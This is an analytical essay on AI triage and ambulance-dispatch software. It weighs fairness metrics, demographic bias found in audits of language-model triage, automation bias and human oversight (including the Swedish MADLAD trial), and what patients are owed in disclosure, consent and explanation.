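If sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) are the same in both groups, the false alarm rate has to be higher where the disease is more common. Lowering group B's rate to 8.9% would make either sensitivity or PPV unequal. If half the flags in group B were still correct, the system could find only 36% of the group's ill people. If it still found 80% of them, 69% of its flags in group B would be correct, compared with 50% in group A. That would require a more accurate model for group B.

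Chouldechova proved a general result, which Young and Matthews discuss, that no system can make all these measures equal when disease rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect. Somebody therefore has to decide which inequality to accept.

The proof allows a system to find the same share of ill people in both groups, so a developer can't use it to defend a model that finds 80% in one and 60% in the other. A better model could also make fewer errors in both groups without contradicting the proof. The proof takes the disease rates as given, but if doctors have missed many cases in group A, the true rates may be closer than they appear in the records.

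The X-ray models are a real example of the conflict. They missed disease in a larger share of ill young people than of ill older people. But when a model found nothing wrong, a young person was less likely than an older one to be ill, because far fewer young people were ill overall. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues focused on missed disease because a patient whom the software wrongly clears may get no treatment.

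A system can also treat groups equally on average while treating identical patients differently. Within each urgency level DeepSeek assigned, hospital admission rates for men and women differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. But changing a patient's gender shifted the rating to women's disadvantage more often than to men's. Doctors decide who is admitted, so comparing admission rates might not reveal a bias that affected both triage and admission.

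The most important measure depends on who is harmed by each error. If the system decides who has a biopsy, the extra false alarms in group B harm healthy people in that group. False alarms in ambulance dispatch may instead delay help for callers from any group. Equal false alarm rates would therefore matter more in screening than in dispatch, where a service has a stronger reason to ensure that the software finds the same share of emergencies in every group.

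### Callers the software may not understand

In tests on written cases, every version of a patient has the same symptoms in the same words, but on the telephone, a caller's accent or language can change which words reach the software. Suppose a cardiac arrest detector that relies on transcripts, as Corti's does, finds 85% of arrests when the transcript is good and 50% when it is poor. If 5% of transcripts are poor for most callers, but 25% are poor for callers with an unfamiliar accent, the detector will find 83% of arrests for most callers and 76% for those with the accent. If callers with the accent make one call in ten, the overall figure still rounds to 83%, so anyone looking only at the average would miss the gap.

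Some of the cardiac arrest calls that one detector missed in live use involved language barriers. Dispatchers struggle with these calls too, but they can ask again or bring in an interpreter.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested whether mentioning a language barrier changes a model's urgency ratings. They added single phrases to 352 real cases from children's emergency care and told the models to ignore everything except clinical facts. A note that the patient needed an interpreter changed the ratings of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in 26% of cases, mostly towards greater urgency. A note that the patient spoke English changed them in 19% of cases, mostly towards less urgency, though it added nothing about the illness. A note that the patient had limited ability to describe symptoms also led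 to less under-triage than a note that the patient understood the condition well.

These results are only partly reassuring, because the note warned the model that communication might be difficult, and the description of the symptoms was still complete and clear. A dispatch system may receive a garbled description with no such warning. Basu worries about software that treats the ability to describe an illness in familiar terms as a sign of medical need, and gives the example of a woman who says only that she feels "just off". A service could set the software to give no recommendation when a transcript is poor, leaving the call to the dispatcher. That would prevent false reassurance, but callers with unfamiliar accents would get less of any benefit the software brings.

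Places with few recorded calls may also get worse service when software decides where ambulances wait. Suppose people in one district avoid calling because they fear the bill or distrust the authorities. Software trained on past calls predicts fewer calls there and stations ambulances elsewhere. Help then takes longer to arrive, more people drive themselves to hospital, and next year's records contain even fewer calls. The forecasts may still look accurate, because they predict calls rather than emergencies.

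Bahamazava (2024) argues in *Modelling of Economic Implications of Bias in AI-Powered Health Emergency Response Systems* that this bias is inefficient as well as unfair. The model assumes that each extra ambulance or crew improves a group's health by less than the one before. If bias moves an ambulance from a district with one to an otherwise similar district with five, the first district loses more than the second gains. The argument is theoretical, uses no measured data, and doesn't hold everywhere. A remote district may have so few emergencies that an ambulance would do more good in the city. The service would then have to decide how much total benefit to give up for more equal access.

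### What the remedies cost

Changing what a model predicts can remove a bias. Predicting illness instead of cost would have given far more Black patients extra help. But in a programme with a fixed 1,000 places, raising the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5% would move 288 places from other patients to Black patients. Predicting illness also requires better records, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses, and the model could still underestimate their needs.

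Setting a separate threshold for each group can make error rates more equal without retraining the model. The fairness of this depends on whether the risk scores are accurate for each group. Suppose the software reports a 5% risk for Black callers whose true risk is 10%, but is accurate for everyone else. Sending ambulances to Black callers at a reported 5% and to everyone else at 10% would mean sending them to all callers at a true risk of 10%. But if the reported risks were correct for everyone, using these thresholds would mean treating a missed emergency as 19 times as bad as a needless dispatch for Black callers and only nine times as bad for everyone else.

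Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raise practical objections as well. The number of thresholds grows quickly as a service divides people by more characteristics, and small groups leave too little data to set them. In the largest X-ray collection, Native American patients account for at most about 1,100 images. Dividing those by two sexes, five age bands and three kinds of insurance leaves an average of about 36 in each group. Racial categories also have unclear boundaries. Sometimes the only way to equalize error rates is to make the system worse for the group it serves better, without directly helping anyone.

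Hiding a patient's identity has different effects on different models. When Young and Matthews removed name, age and gender, the share of pairs in which Gemini-3-Flash's rating changed fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, and its agreement with nurses barely declined, but Nemotron's agreement fell by half. Age and sex can also be medically relevant, and other details may reveal the hidden information. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) examines such indirect clues, which can include the names of a patient's medicines.

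Telling a model to be fair can make its decisions less fair. With such an instruction, the share of pairs in which GPT-4.1-Nano changed its rating rose from 9.9% to 38.1%. Step-by-step reasoning reduced demographic differences in the study by Lee, Shang and colleagues, but it made changed ratings more common in four of the five models that Young and Matthews tested. A hospital would have to test each fix on the model it plans to use.

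Further training on triage cases worked better for Aljohani and colleagues, reducing the share of ratings that Qwen2.5-7B changed from 16% to 5% across all the added phrases. The trained model still raised the urgency in every case when told that the child was having a seizure, so it had not simply learned to ignore new information. But the training treated nurses' ratings as the correct answers, so the model may have learned any bias they contain. It also lowered the urgency of 10.5% of cases when told that the patient had arrived during a busy night or weekend, compared with 6.5% for a weekday.

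Services need to audit results by group to tell whether any of these remedies works, and this can be slow. An auditor needs about 200 emergencies in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. In the Copenhagen trial, the software processed 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests in about 16 months. A language group with 5% of those arrests would take nearly five years to reach 200, and by then the service might have replaced the software. Services could pool their records to get an answer sooner. They would also have to record callers' language or ethnicity, which some callers may not want to disclose.

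### Are clinicians any fairer?

Defenders of triage software can point out that clinicians are biased too. The audit Basu describes found unequal errors in ordinary human triage, so rejecting software until it is free of bias could leave patients with worse triage. Software is also easier to test for bias. Young and Matthews collected 374,275 ratings and could change a patient's gender while keeping everything else the same. The same test wouldn't work on a nurse, who would notice being asked to assess the same patient twice, once as a man and once as a woman.

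Critics reply that one model repeats its error everywhere it is used. The product in Obermeyer's study scored about 70 million patients a year in the United States, according to SCAN Health Plan. An error that affected one in 1,000 of them would reach 70,000 people a year. If a nurse underestimates how ill a patient is, another nurse or another hospital may assess the patient better, but a second hospital that uses the same software as the first may repeat the mistake.

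This reply is strongest when clinicians' errors are independent, and often they aren't. In the audit, the racial gap remained when results from 21 emergency departments were combined, so the nurses' differences did not cancel out. Uniform software is also easier to correct, because a single update can fix a fault everywhere, while retraining thousands of nurses takes years. But someone has to find the fault first, and a hospital that never checks results by group may use the faulty version for years.

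Models don't always repeat clinicians' biases. Young and Matthews note that among people in hospital with heart attacks, women died at a higher rate than men, but the gap was widest at younger ages and disappeared in old age. Gemini-3-Flash's ratings had the opposite pattern. They slightly favoured women under 45, but when the gender of a patient over 65 was changed, the model rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man. A nurse and the model might therefore catch some of each other's errors if the nurse assesses the patient before seeing the model's rating.

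## Does human supervision make the decisions better?

The usual safeguard against a model's errors is to let it advise and leave the decision to a person. This works only if people use the advice well. They can reject correct advice or accept incorrect advice, and researchers have measured both errors in randomised trials.

### A trial with too few ambulances

The most direct evidence from emergency care is the Swedish dispatch trial, MADLAD. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues ran it from February 2021 to December 2024 in Uppsala and Västmanland, two regions with about 499,000 people and at most 32 ambulances on duty (*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, 2026). Nurses answer the calls and assign priorities, and a separate dispatcher sends the vehicles. The dispatch centres usually keep an ambulance in reserve for the next life-threatening call, so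 a shortage mostly affects patients who need an ambulance but not urgently. The trial covered only adults in this lower-priority group, whose median age was 77.

When an ambulance became free and at least two of these patients were waiting, the dispatcher selected them on the screen and pressed a button. The system calculated their risk scores and then, at random, either marked the patient with the highest score or hid the scores. Dispatchers were supposed to leave out cases where something other than illness determined the priority, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold. In both groups, dispatchers talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and then chose which patient would get the ambulance first.

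The model predicted four outcomes, and its score gave them different weights:

| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| The crew's first check finds a problem with airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness | 4 |
| The ambulance drives to hospital with lights and sirens | 2 |
| The crew gives treatment, such as oxygen or medicine, or alerts the hospital | 1 |
| The patient enters hospital within 72 hours or dies within 30 days | 1 |

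The first outcome counts as much as the other three together. Suppose the model gives one patient probabilities of 30%, 10%, 40% and 40% for the four outcomes, and another 10%, 10%, 60% and 80%. The first patient scores 2.2 and the second 2.0, so the first gets the ambulance, although the second is twice as likely to need a hospital bed or die.

The researchers chose these weights to make the score behave like the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which rates how abnormal a patient's vital signs are. They also used NEWS to judge the decisions. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to a patient who turned out to have the highest NEWS, including ties.

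| Who chose | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the advice | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the advice | 68.3% |
| The model alone (estimate) | 72.2% |
| The model when confident, dispatchers otherwise (estimate) | 71.8% |

The trial included 1,245 of these shortages, and dispatchers were shown the advice in 660 of them. The odds of a correct decision were 1.28 times as high with the advice (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, where 1.00 means no effect). Without the advice, dispatchers did only about seven percentage points better than chance, which suggests that comparing two patients by telephone is hard.

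In Copenhagen, dispatchers had largely ignored a model's alerts. The Swedish dispatchers chose the model's top-ranked patient 80.9% of the time when they could see the ranking and 54.0% when they couldn't. They still overrode it in about 126 of the 660 cases. Based on the estimate of 72.2%, they would have made about 26 more correct decisions if they had always followed the model's ranking.

The screen also showed how confident the model was, in red for high confidence and orange for low. The model's first choice was correct in 78.5% of the high-confidence cases and 67.4% of the others. Dispatchers hardly used this information, following the model in 81.7% of the high-confidence cases and 80.3% of the others. Letting the model decide alone when it was confident would have raised accuracy to an estimated 71.8% and left roughly half the decisions to people. But the dispatchers had seen the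 model's advice and usually followed it, so we can't infer from this estimate how well they would handle the low-confidence cases without it.

The two estimates call for caution, partly because the researchers had not planned them in advance. NEWS also measures vital signs, not survival, and someone having a stroke may have fairly normal vital signs, so some overrides that counted as mistakes may have been good decisions. Using NEWS probably gave the model some advantage too, because Spangler and colleagues tuned the model's weights to imitate it. They argue that NEWS is a fair test because they did not train the model to predict it.

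The main result is also fragile. The researchers stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. They filled in missing vital signs with a method that uses random numbers, and they found that changing the random seed could change whether the result was statistically significant. The groups were uneven, apparently because some dispatchers repeated the request when the system hid the advice.

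A similar pattern has appeared in diagnosis. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to 50 physicians, half of whom were randomly assigned access to a language model (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). Access did not significantly improve their reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial found a modest improvement, and that training doctors to use the models may increase the benefit.

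### Following advice that is wrong

In other experiments, people trust the software too much, so telling them to trust it more may not be the best solution, even if they lose accuracy by overriding good advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A dispatcher makes the second kind of error when a caller describes a cardiac arrest but the dispatcher doesn't suspect one because no alert has appeared.

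Most experiments test the first kind. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
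|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The study used a fictional product with a high error rate, so its figures may not apply to a real one.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When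 AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their first-choice diagnosis was correct less often (76.1% against 90.5%). The others had good advice in all six cases, so part of the gap could come from help that the first group never received, and the result doesn't show that bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did compare the two. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without any.

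Doctors can also improve on poor advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a model that recommends how much fluid and blood-pressure-raising medicine to give patients with sepsis. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations seemed better overall than what the doctors had done, but not in some kinds of complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians complex written cases, and five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment.

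Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one the experts rated optimal 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the physicians with advice had always followed it, they would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. They did better partly because they often adjusted a poor recommendation to a neighbouring dose instead of accepting or ignoring it. One participant spent more time on the patient because it felt as though "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". However, physicians with advice were about as likely to adopt the model's exact plan when it was poor as when it was good, so some automation bias remained.

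There is less evidence from everyday practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments. Physicians who had the chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who didn't, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's assessments, so we don't know whether the physicians would have caught any.

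### When does an override help?

Following the model's advice more often would apparently have improved decisions in the Swedish trial but made them much worse in the sepsis experiment. The difference depends on how good the advice is and how well people can tell good advice from bad.

Suppose two patients are waiting, and the software picks the sicker one with probability *a*. A supervisor overrides a correct choice with probability *f* and a wrong one with probability *c*. Together they pick the sicker patient with probability:

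*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This is greater than *a*, the software's accuracy by itself, only if the supervisor corrects more mistakes than they introduce. That requires:

*c* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

| Accuracy of the software | How many times as likely the supervisor must be to override a wrong choice as a correct one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 72% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

If each of the 126 overrides in the Swedish data either corrected a mistake or introduced one, about 50 corrected mistakes and 76 introduced them. On that assumption, the dispatchers overrode about 27% of the model's wrong choices and 16% of its correct ones. They had some ability to recognise bad advice, since they were 1.7 times as likely to reject it as good advice, but they needed to be more than 2.6 times as likely to correct more mistakes than they introduced. These numbers are approximate because some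 patients tied and some cases involved more than two people.

In the sepsis experiment, by contrast, the advice was usually not optimal, so physicians risked much less by changing it. The formula doesn't apply exactly to this experiment, because each case had at least 14 possible treatments.

Human supervision becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as software improves. If software makes ten mistakes in 1,000 cases, a supervisor who corrects all ten but also wrongly overrides ten correct decisions leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. A supervisor who never overrides the software adds no errors but also catches none. A service might still count that person as human oversight, and patients might believe someone was checking the decisions.

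The dilemma is less severe when some errors do far more harm than others. A supervisor who steps in only when the software seems to have missed something deadly can do a lot of good, even if the overrides lower overall accuracy. To find out whether this happens, a service would have to record each override, why the dispatcher made it and what happened to every patient involved.

### What a supervisor needs

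A supervisor first needs enough time to disagree. If checking a decision takes three minutes and the software makes 60 decisions an hour, one person can properly check only 20. TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* notes that in many accidents with partly automated cars, the driver could not realistically have intervened in time, but may still get the blame.

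In the Swedish trial, the median time between the dispatcher's request and the ambulance assignment was 96 seconds with the advice and 202 seconds without it. Faster dispatch helps the patient who goes first, but it may also mean that dispatchers and nurses spent less time discussing the choice. Tiredness also makes checking harder. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the Pakistani trial, lists long shifts among the reasons doctors might accept a model's answer uncritically.

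A supervisor also needs information that the software lacks. The Swedish model used the nurses' notes and recorded answers, but not the sound of the call. A nurse who wrote "short of breath" might remember that the caller could barely finish a word, which would be a good reason to override a low score. Someone who sees only the notes and the score has much less basis for overriding it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its answers become harder to check. Explaining the answers doesn't reliably solve this and sometimes increases people's trust in wrong advice.

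Extra information can help if it points to the answers that need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians, who each had six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

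The traffic lights worked better than Sweden's red and orange markings, perhaps because they were produced by other models, while the markings showed the first model's own confidence. The physicians were also studying written cases, while the dispatchers had real patients waiting. But other models may detect planted errors more reliably than natural ones. If all the models learned the same mistake from similar data, the light could be green when the advice was wrong.

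Giving people more freedom to choose doesn't always improve their decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues expected physicians to reason more independently if they saw several options instead of a single recommendation. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.9% of the time when shown two or three options, and 42.9% of the time when shown a list of treatments to avoid. Both figures were lower than with the single recommendation, though only the second difference was statistically significant. Some physicians found conflicting options confusing.

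Supervisors also need authority, and an override button alone doesn't provide it. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, warns that operators can keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt the system or disagree with it. Seattle's fire department doesn't penalise dispatchers who ignore its system's prompts, but that protection would mean little if managers praised high transfer rates or if there were no ambulance to send instead. Longo argues that people must be able to understand and contest what a system does, both at the time and when the service later reviews the decisions.

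The review matters because dispatchers can't learn from overrides whose results they never see. In the Swedish trial, neither the dispatchers' use of the advice nor their accuracy without it improved measurably over nearly four years. After each shift, a service could show dispatchers the model's ranking next to the vital signs of the patient who got the first ambulance and of those who waited. The trial collected this information for research. Seeing it might help dispatchers learn that their overrides tend to be right for one kind of complaint and wrong for another.

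Staff also need the skill to form their own judgement. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use language models to get answers may not learn to list possible diagnoses themselves or to revise them as a patient's condition changes. A hospital may then later have fewer doctors who can supervise the software, even if its current staff supervise it well.

### Advice, shared work or full autonomy

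A person can do more than approve or reject one recommendation at a time. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of dividing the work between a person and an AI in a simulated pandemic. They ran the experiment in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared running out of beds. Twenty-one people without medical training played a doctor who had to assign each patient to one of three intensive care beds, assign them to one of six ward beds or send them home.

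Participants dealt with 16 patients alone, and then with 16 more in each of three arrangements. In one, the software gave advice. In another, participants assigned some patients to the software and decided about the rest themselves. In the third, the software decided about every patient, following the medical guidelines and the participant's answers to questions about whom to favour. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues had earlier tested three designs with different degrees of autonomy in a similar simulation (*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, 2021).

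Decisions followed the guidelines most often when people and software shared the patients, and next most often when the software only advised. Both arrangements also saved more of the simulated patients than full autonomy did. Full autonomy brought no statistically significant improvement in adherence to the guidelines over participants working alone. Yet participants did not report feeling significantly less in control when the software decided everything, so supervisors' own reports may be a poor measure of whether they are in control.

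The software in this experiment was simple, which may explain much of the result. It scored the severity of each patient's symptoms, adjusted the score for fitness and social traits such as age and profession, and gave intensive care beds to patients above a cut-off until none were left. Many participants planned ahead, sending a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward in case someone worse arrived. The experiment therefore shows that people can improve on a crude rule, but not that they could improve on a better model. Everyone also worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the later improvement.

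When the software and the participant shared the patients, the software passed hard cases back to the participant if several patients had similar scores. It also alerted the participant if the right kind of bed had run out. Letting the Swedish model decide only when it was confident would divide the work similarly. Both results suggest that a person's time is better spent on the doubtful cases than on checking every decision. But this works only if the software can identify the doubtful cases, and van den Bosch and colleagues point out that separating easy cases from difficult ones in advance may be harder than it seems.

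### Does a human decision have value in itself?

Some people would want a person to decide even if the software decided better. One reason, given by scholars whom van den Bosch and colleagues cite, is that moral decisions require virtue or moral character, which software lacks. On this view, deciding who gets the last bed is a moral act that software can only imitate. But a decision-maker's character doesn't determine how good the decision is for the patients. A compassionate dispatcher can still send the ambulance to the less ill of two people and leave the sicker one waiting.

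Defenders of human judgement also argue that people notice reasons nobody thought to put into the software. A dispatcher might learn that one of two equally ill patients is caring for a small child alone. This is a strong argument against judging decisions by measures that may be too narrow, such as a vital-signs score. But if people do notice more of what matters, their decisions should turn out better when researchers measure all of it. The argument gives no reason to prefer human decisions that are worse even by that fuller measure.

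van der Waa and colleagues give a different reason. Artificial agents have no legal standing, so people must be accountable for what they do, and people therefore need control over them. That control doesn't have to mean deciding about each patient. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that people can also exercise it beforehand, by setting the conditions under which software may act and the rules it must follow. A health authority that chooses a priority rule and checks how the software applies it has made a human decision about every patient, although nobody has considered each of them individually. Human control is also no guarantee of good decisions. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* stresses that a system can be under such control and still produce results that society finds morally unacceptable.

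The remaining argument is that patients are owed the attention of someone who understands what it means to suffer or die. Even if a dispatcher and a model chose the sicker patient equally often, many people would still prefer the dispatcher, so human attention may well have some value of its own. It is harder to say how many worse decisions that value could justify. In Sweden, the model alone would have chosen the sicker patient in an estimated four or so more cases per 100 than dispatchers with its advice. Anyone who preferred the dispatchers for this reason would have to justify the wait to the sicker patients in those cases.

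The answer may depend on what people would accept before knowing which patient they would be. Some might accept four more mistakes in 100 to have a person decide, if a mistake usually meant that a stable patient waited a little longer. Few would accept the same number if the patients were in cardiac arrest. The case for letting people choose a human decision-maker is also weaker in dispatch than in diagnosis, because the extra mistakes may harm other callers.

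A related argument is that somebody should feel the moral burden of leaving a patient without a bed. Participants in the Dutch experiment reported less of this burden when the software decided for them. If nobody in a service feels it, shortages might become too easy to accept. But constantly facing such choices can harm staff. Managers who set the rule and read about its victims could feel some of the burden without deciding each case.

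If human attention has value in itself, keeping a supervisor in the process may not preserve it. Van den Bosch and colleagues note that in an earlier study, medical experts tended to distance themselves from the software's decisions, even though the researchers had told them to stay critical. A dispatcher who accepts every recommendation within seconds hasn't given the patient much human attention, even if the dispatcher is recorded as having made the decision.

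## What is owed to the patient?

In the Seattle case, a woman's father feels weak and dizzy, and the dispatcher follows a software prompt to transfer her to the nurse line. She might want to know that software suggested the transfer, to refuse to have software assess her father, to hear why it rated him as able to wait, or to have a person look at the case again. Each claim protects something different, and an emergency affects each differently.

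### Being told that software is involved

*Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* points out that patients who know software helped read their scan can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that nobody else would notice. If the woman knew that software had rated her father as able to wait, she might mention a pain in his chest that she had left out. Many patients wouldn't think to ask whether software was used. In a survey of 313 patients in a San Francisco hospital system that serves many people on low incomes, only 43% had heard of AI being used to diagnose disease (*Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, 2026). Just 5% of those invited took part, so the figure is uncertain.

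Doctors use many tools without telling their patients. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a focus group member asked whether surgeons should also need permission for the type of suture they use. One patient in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) said of his physician, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another patient wanted to be told, because the software would have influenced the physician's opinion. The comparison with sutures suits software that schedules appointments, but it fits triage software less well, because a triage score can determine whether someone gets an ambulance now or in several hours.

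Many proposals tie the duty to tell patients about AI to how much it affects their care. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) recommends that doctors generally tell patients when AI meaningfully influences a diagnosis or the choice of treatment. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) propose a simpler minimum, that health professionals tell patients whenever they have used AI advice and give further details if asked.

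Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required disclosure when a person interacts directly with an AI system. This requirement would cover a voice agent that answers the phone, but probably not software that silently monitors a dispatcher's call. Italian law goes further and requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

In an emergency there may be no time for a full explanation. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a layered explanation for ordinary appointments that takes 60 to 90 seconds, almost as long as dispatchers in the Swedish trial typically took to assign an ambulance with the model's advice. Waitzman and Abramowitz instead suggest general notices and public campaigns, with a conversation afterwards when none was possible at the time. Patients would need that conversation to learn what the software did in their case, because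 they can learn from a notice only that the service uses it.

### Consenting and refusing

A patient can consent to an operation without knowing that a model recommended it. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) therefore separates three questions: whether the patient consented to the treatment, whether the software's role was important to the patient's choice, and whether the hospital may use the patient's data.

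Consent protects people's control over their own bodies, even when their care is good. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) describes a patient whose eyelid drooped after surgeons removed a benign growth in 1999. The treatment was appropriate, but the court held that the hospital had wronged the patient by not clearly disclosing this risk, which denied them the chance to decline.

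An unconscious patient can't consent, and waiting until they can might kill them. Many legal systems therefore let doctors treat without consent in an emergency. Under Chinese regulations from 2018, a hospital's head or an authorised deputy can approve urgent "medical measures" if neither the patient nor close relatives can give an opinion. The usual moral justification for such exceptions is that almost anyone in the patient's position would want the treatment, which is for their own benefit.

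Presumed consent doesn't justify ranking patients against each other. Putting one caller first makes another wait, and we can't presume that the second caller would have agreed. But nurses and dispatchers have never needed patients' consent to rank them. Ranking is justified, if at all, by a fair rule applied accurately. If a caller is wrongly placed last, the error wrongs them equally whether software or a nurse made it.

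One patient's refusal to be ranked by software also affects others in the queue. Suppose 5% of patients refuse, and each decision compares two patients. In about 98 of every 1,000 decisions, at least one of the two will have refused, so the software can't compare them. If its advice improves decisions as much as it seemed to in Sweden, about six more of the 1,000 decisions will be wrong. If 30% refuse, about 30 more will be wrong. A service might accept six extra mistakes out of respect for people's objections, but 30 would be harder to defend to the patients who waited.

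The service would also have to decide where in the queue to put patients who refuse. It shouldn't punish them by sending them to the back or reward them by moving them to the front, so the fairest option is probably for a dispatcher to place them using the same priority rule. Patients in the Swedish trial weren't asked at the time, because they were enrolled under a waiver of consent. They could withdraw later, but that couldn't change who had got the ambulance.

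Refusal is easier to respect in diagnosis, where the patient bears most of the risk, but the law is unclear on whether a patient could stop software from analysing a slide of their tissue. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (2023) notes that patients in the UK can refuse treatment for any reason, but that professionals traditionally decide how to process samples.

*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026) argues that patients have the strongest case for refusing AI when it threatens privacy, human oversight or equal care, and a weaker case when the hospital would have to maintain a parallel service for them. The right to refuse is also of little use to a patient who has no reasonable alternative. Respondents in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (2025) wondered what would happen if AI became the standard way to read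 scans and people lost the skill. One respondent also feared that professionals would use consent to shift responsibility for AI onto patients.

### Receiving reasons

Some philosophers argue that proven accuracy matters more in medical software than explanations do. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because in theory this would stop cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, doctors should use software that works even if nobody knows why, as they already do with some drugs.

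Insisting on an explanation can also lead to deaths. Suppose an opaque system finds 90% of dangerous cases and one that people can understand finds 85%. Among 1,000 such cases, the second system would miss 50 more.

The best-known counterexample comes from pneumonia research by Caruana and colleagues. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct the weight given to asthma.

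Those who put accuracy first reply that the network was right about who died under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who could wait without testing it on that decision. A test should reveal the problem, but it may expose patients to it first. Someone who reads a transparent model may find the fault before any patient is harmed, provided they recognise that the rule is wrong. Many people would notice something odd about a rule that treats asthma as protective, but a fault that fits medical expectations could go unnoticed.

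Critics also point out that an accurate prediction helps only if clinicians use it well, so a slightly less accurate system they understand might save more patients. Copenhagen's dispatchers largely ignored the unexplained alerts, though nobody tested whether explanations would have changed that. Gerdes (2025) adds that accuracy without explanation could lead to "double paternalism", in which the physician follows software they don't understand and the patient then follows the physician.

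But research on automation bias showed that explanations don't reliably help clinicians spot a wrong output in the moment. The traffic-light warnings that did help physicians indicated how reliable each recommendation was likely to be, without giving the reasons for it. Reasons may still help someone with independent information. If the software says it rated a caller as low risk because he is "breathing normally", a dispatcher who heard him gasping can tell that the transcript is wrong.

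*The role of explainability in AI‑supported medical decision‑making* (Gerdes, 2024) proposes combining practical, incomplete explanations with thorough testing in real clinics. Using both seems better than choosing one, because testing shows how often a system fails, and an explanation can help a patient argue that it has failed in their case.

Ploug and Holm argue that an explanation should give patients what they need to contest a diagnosis, and they list 13 pieces of information it should include.

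| What the patient might contest | What the patient should be able to find out |
|---|---|
| Use of personal data | Which types of data the system used; where they came from |
| Bias | What data the system learned from; who labelled them; which tests for bias it underwent |
| Accuracy | How well it performs; how this was tested; which inputs mattered most in this case; which other diagnoses were possible; what would lead to a new decision |
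| Division of work | What the AI did; what health professionals did; who is responsible |

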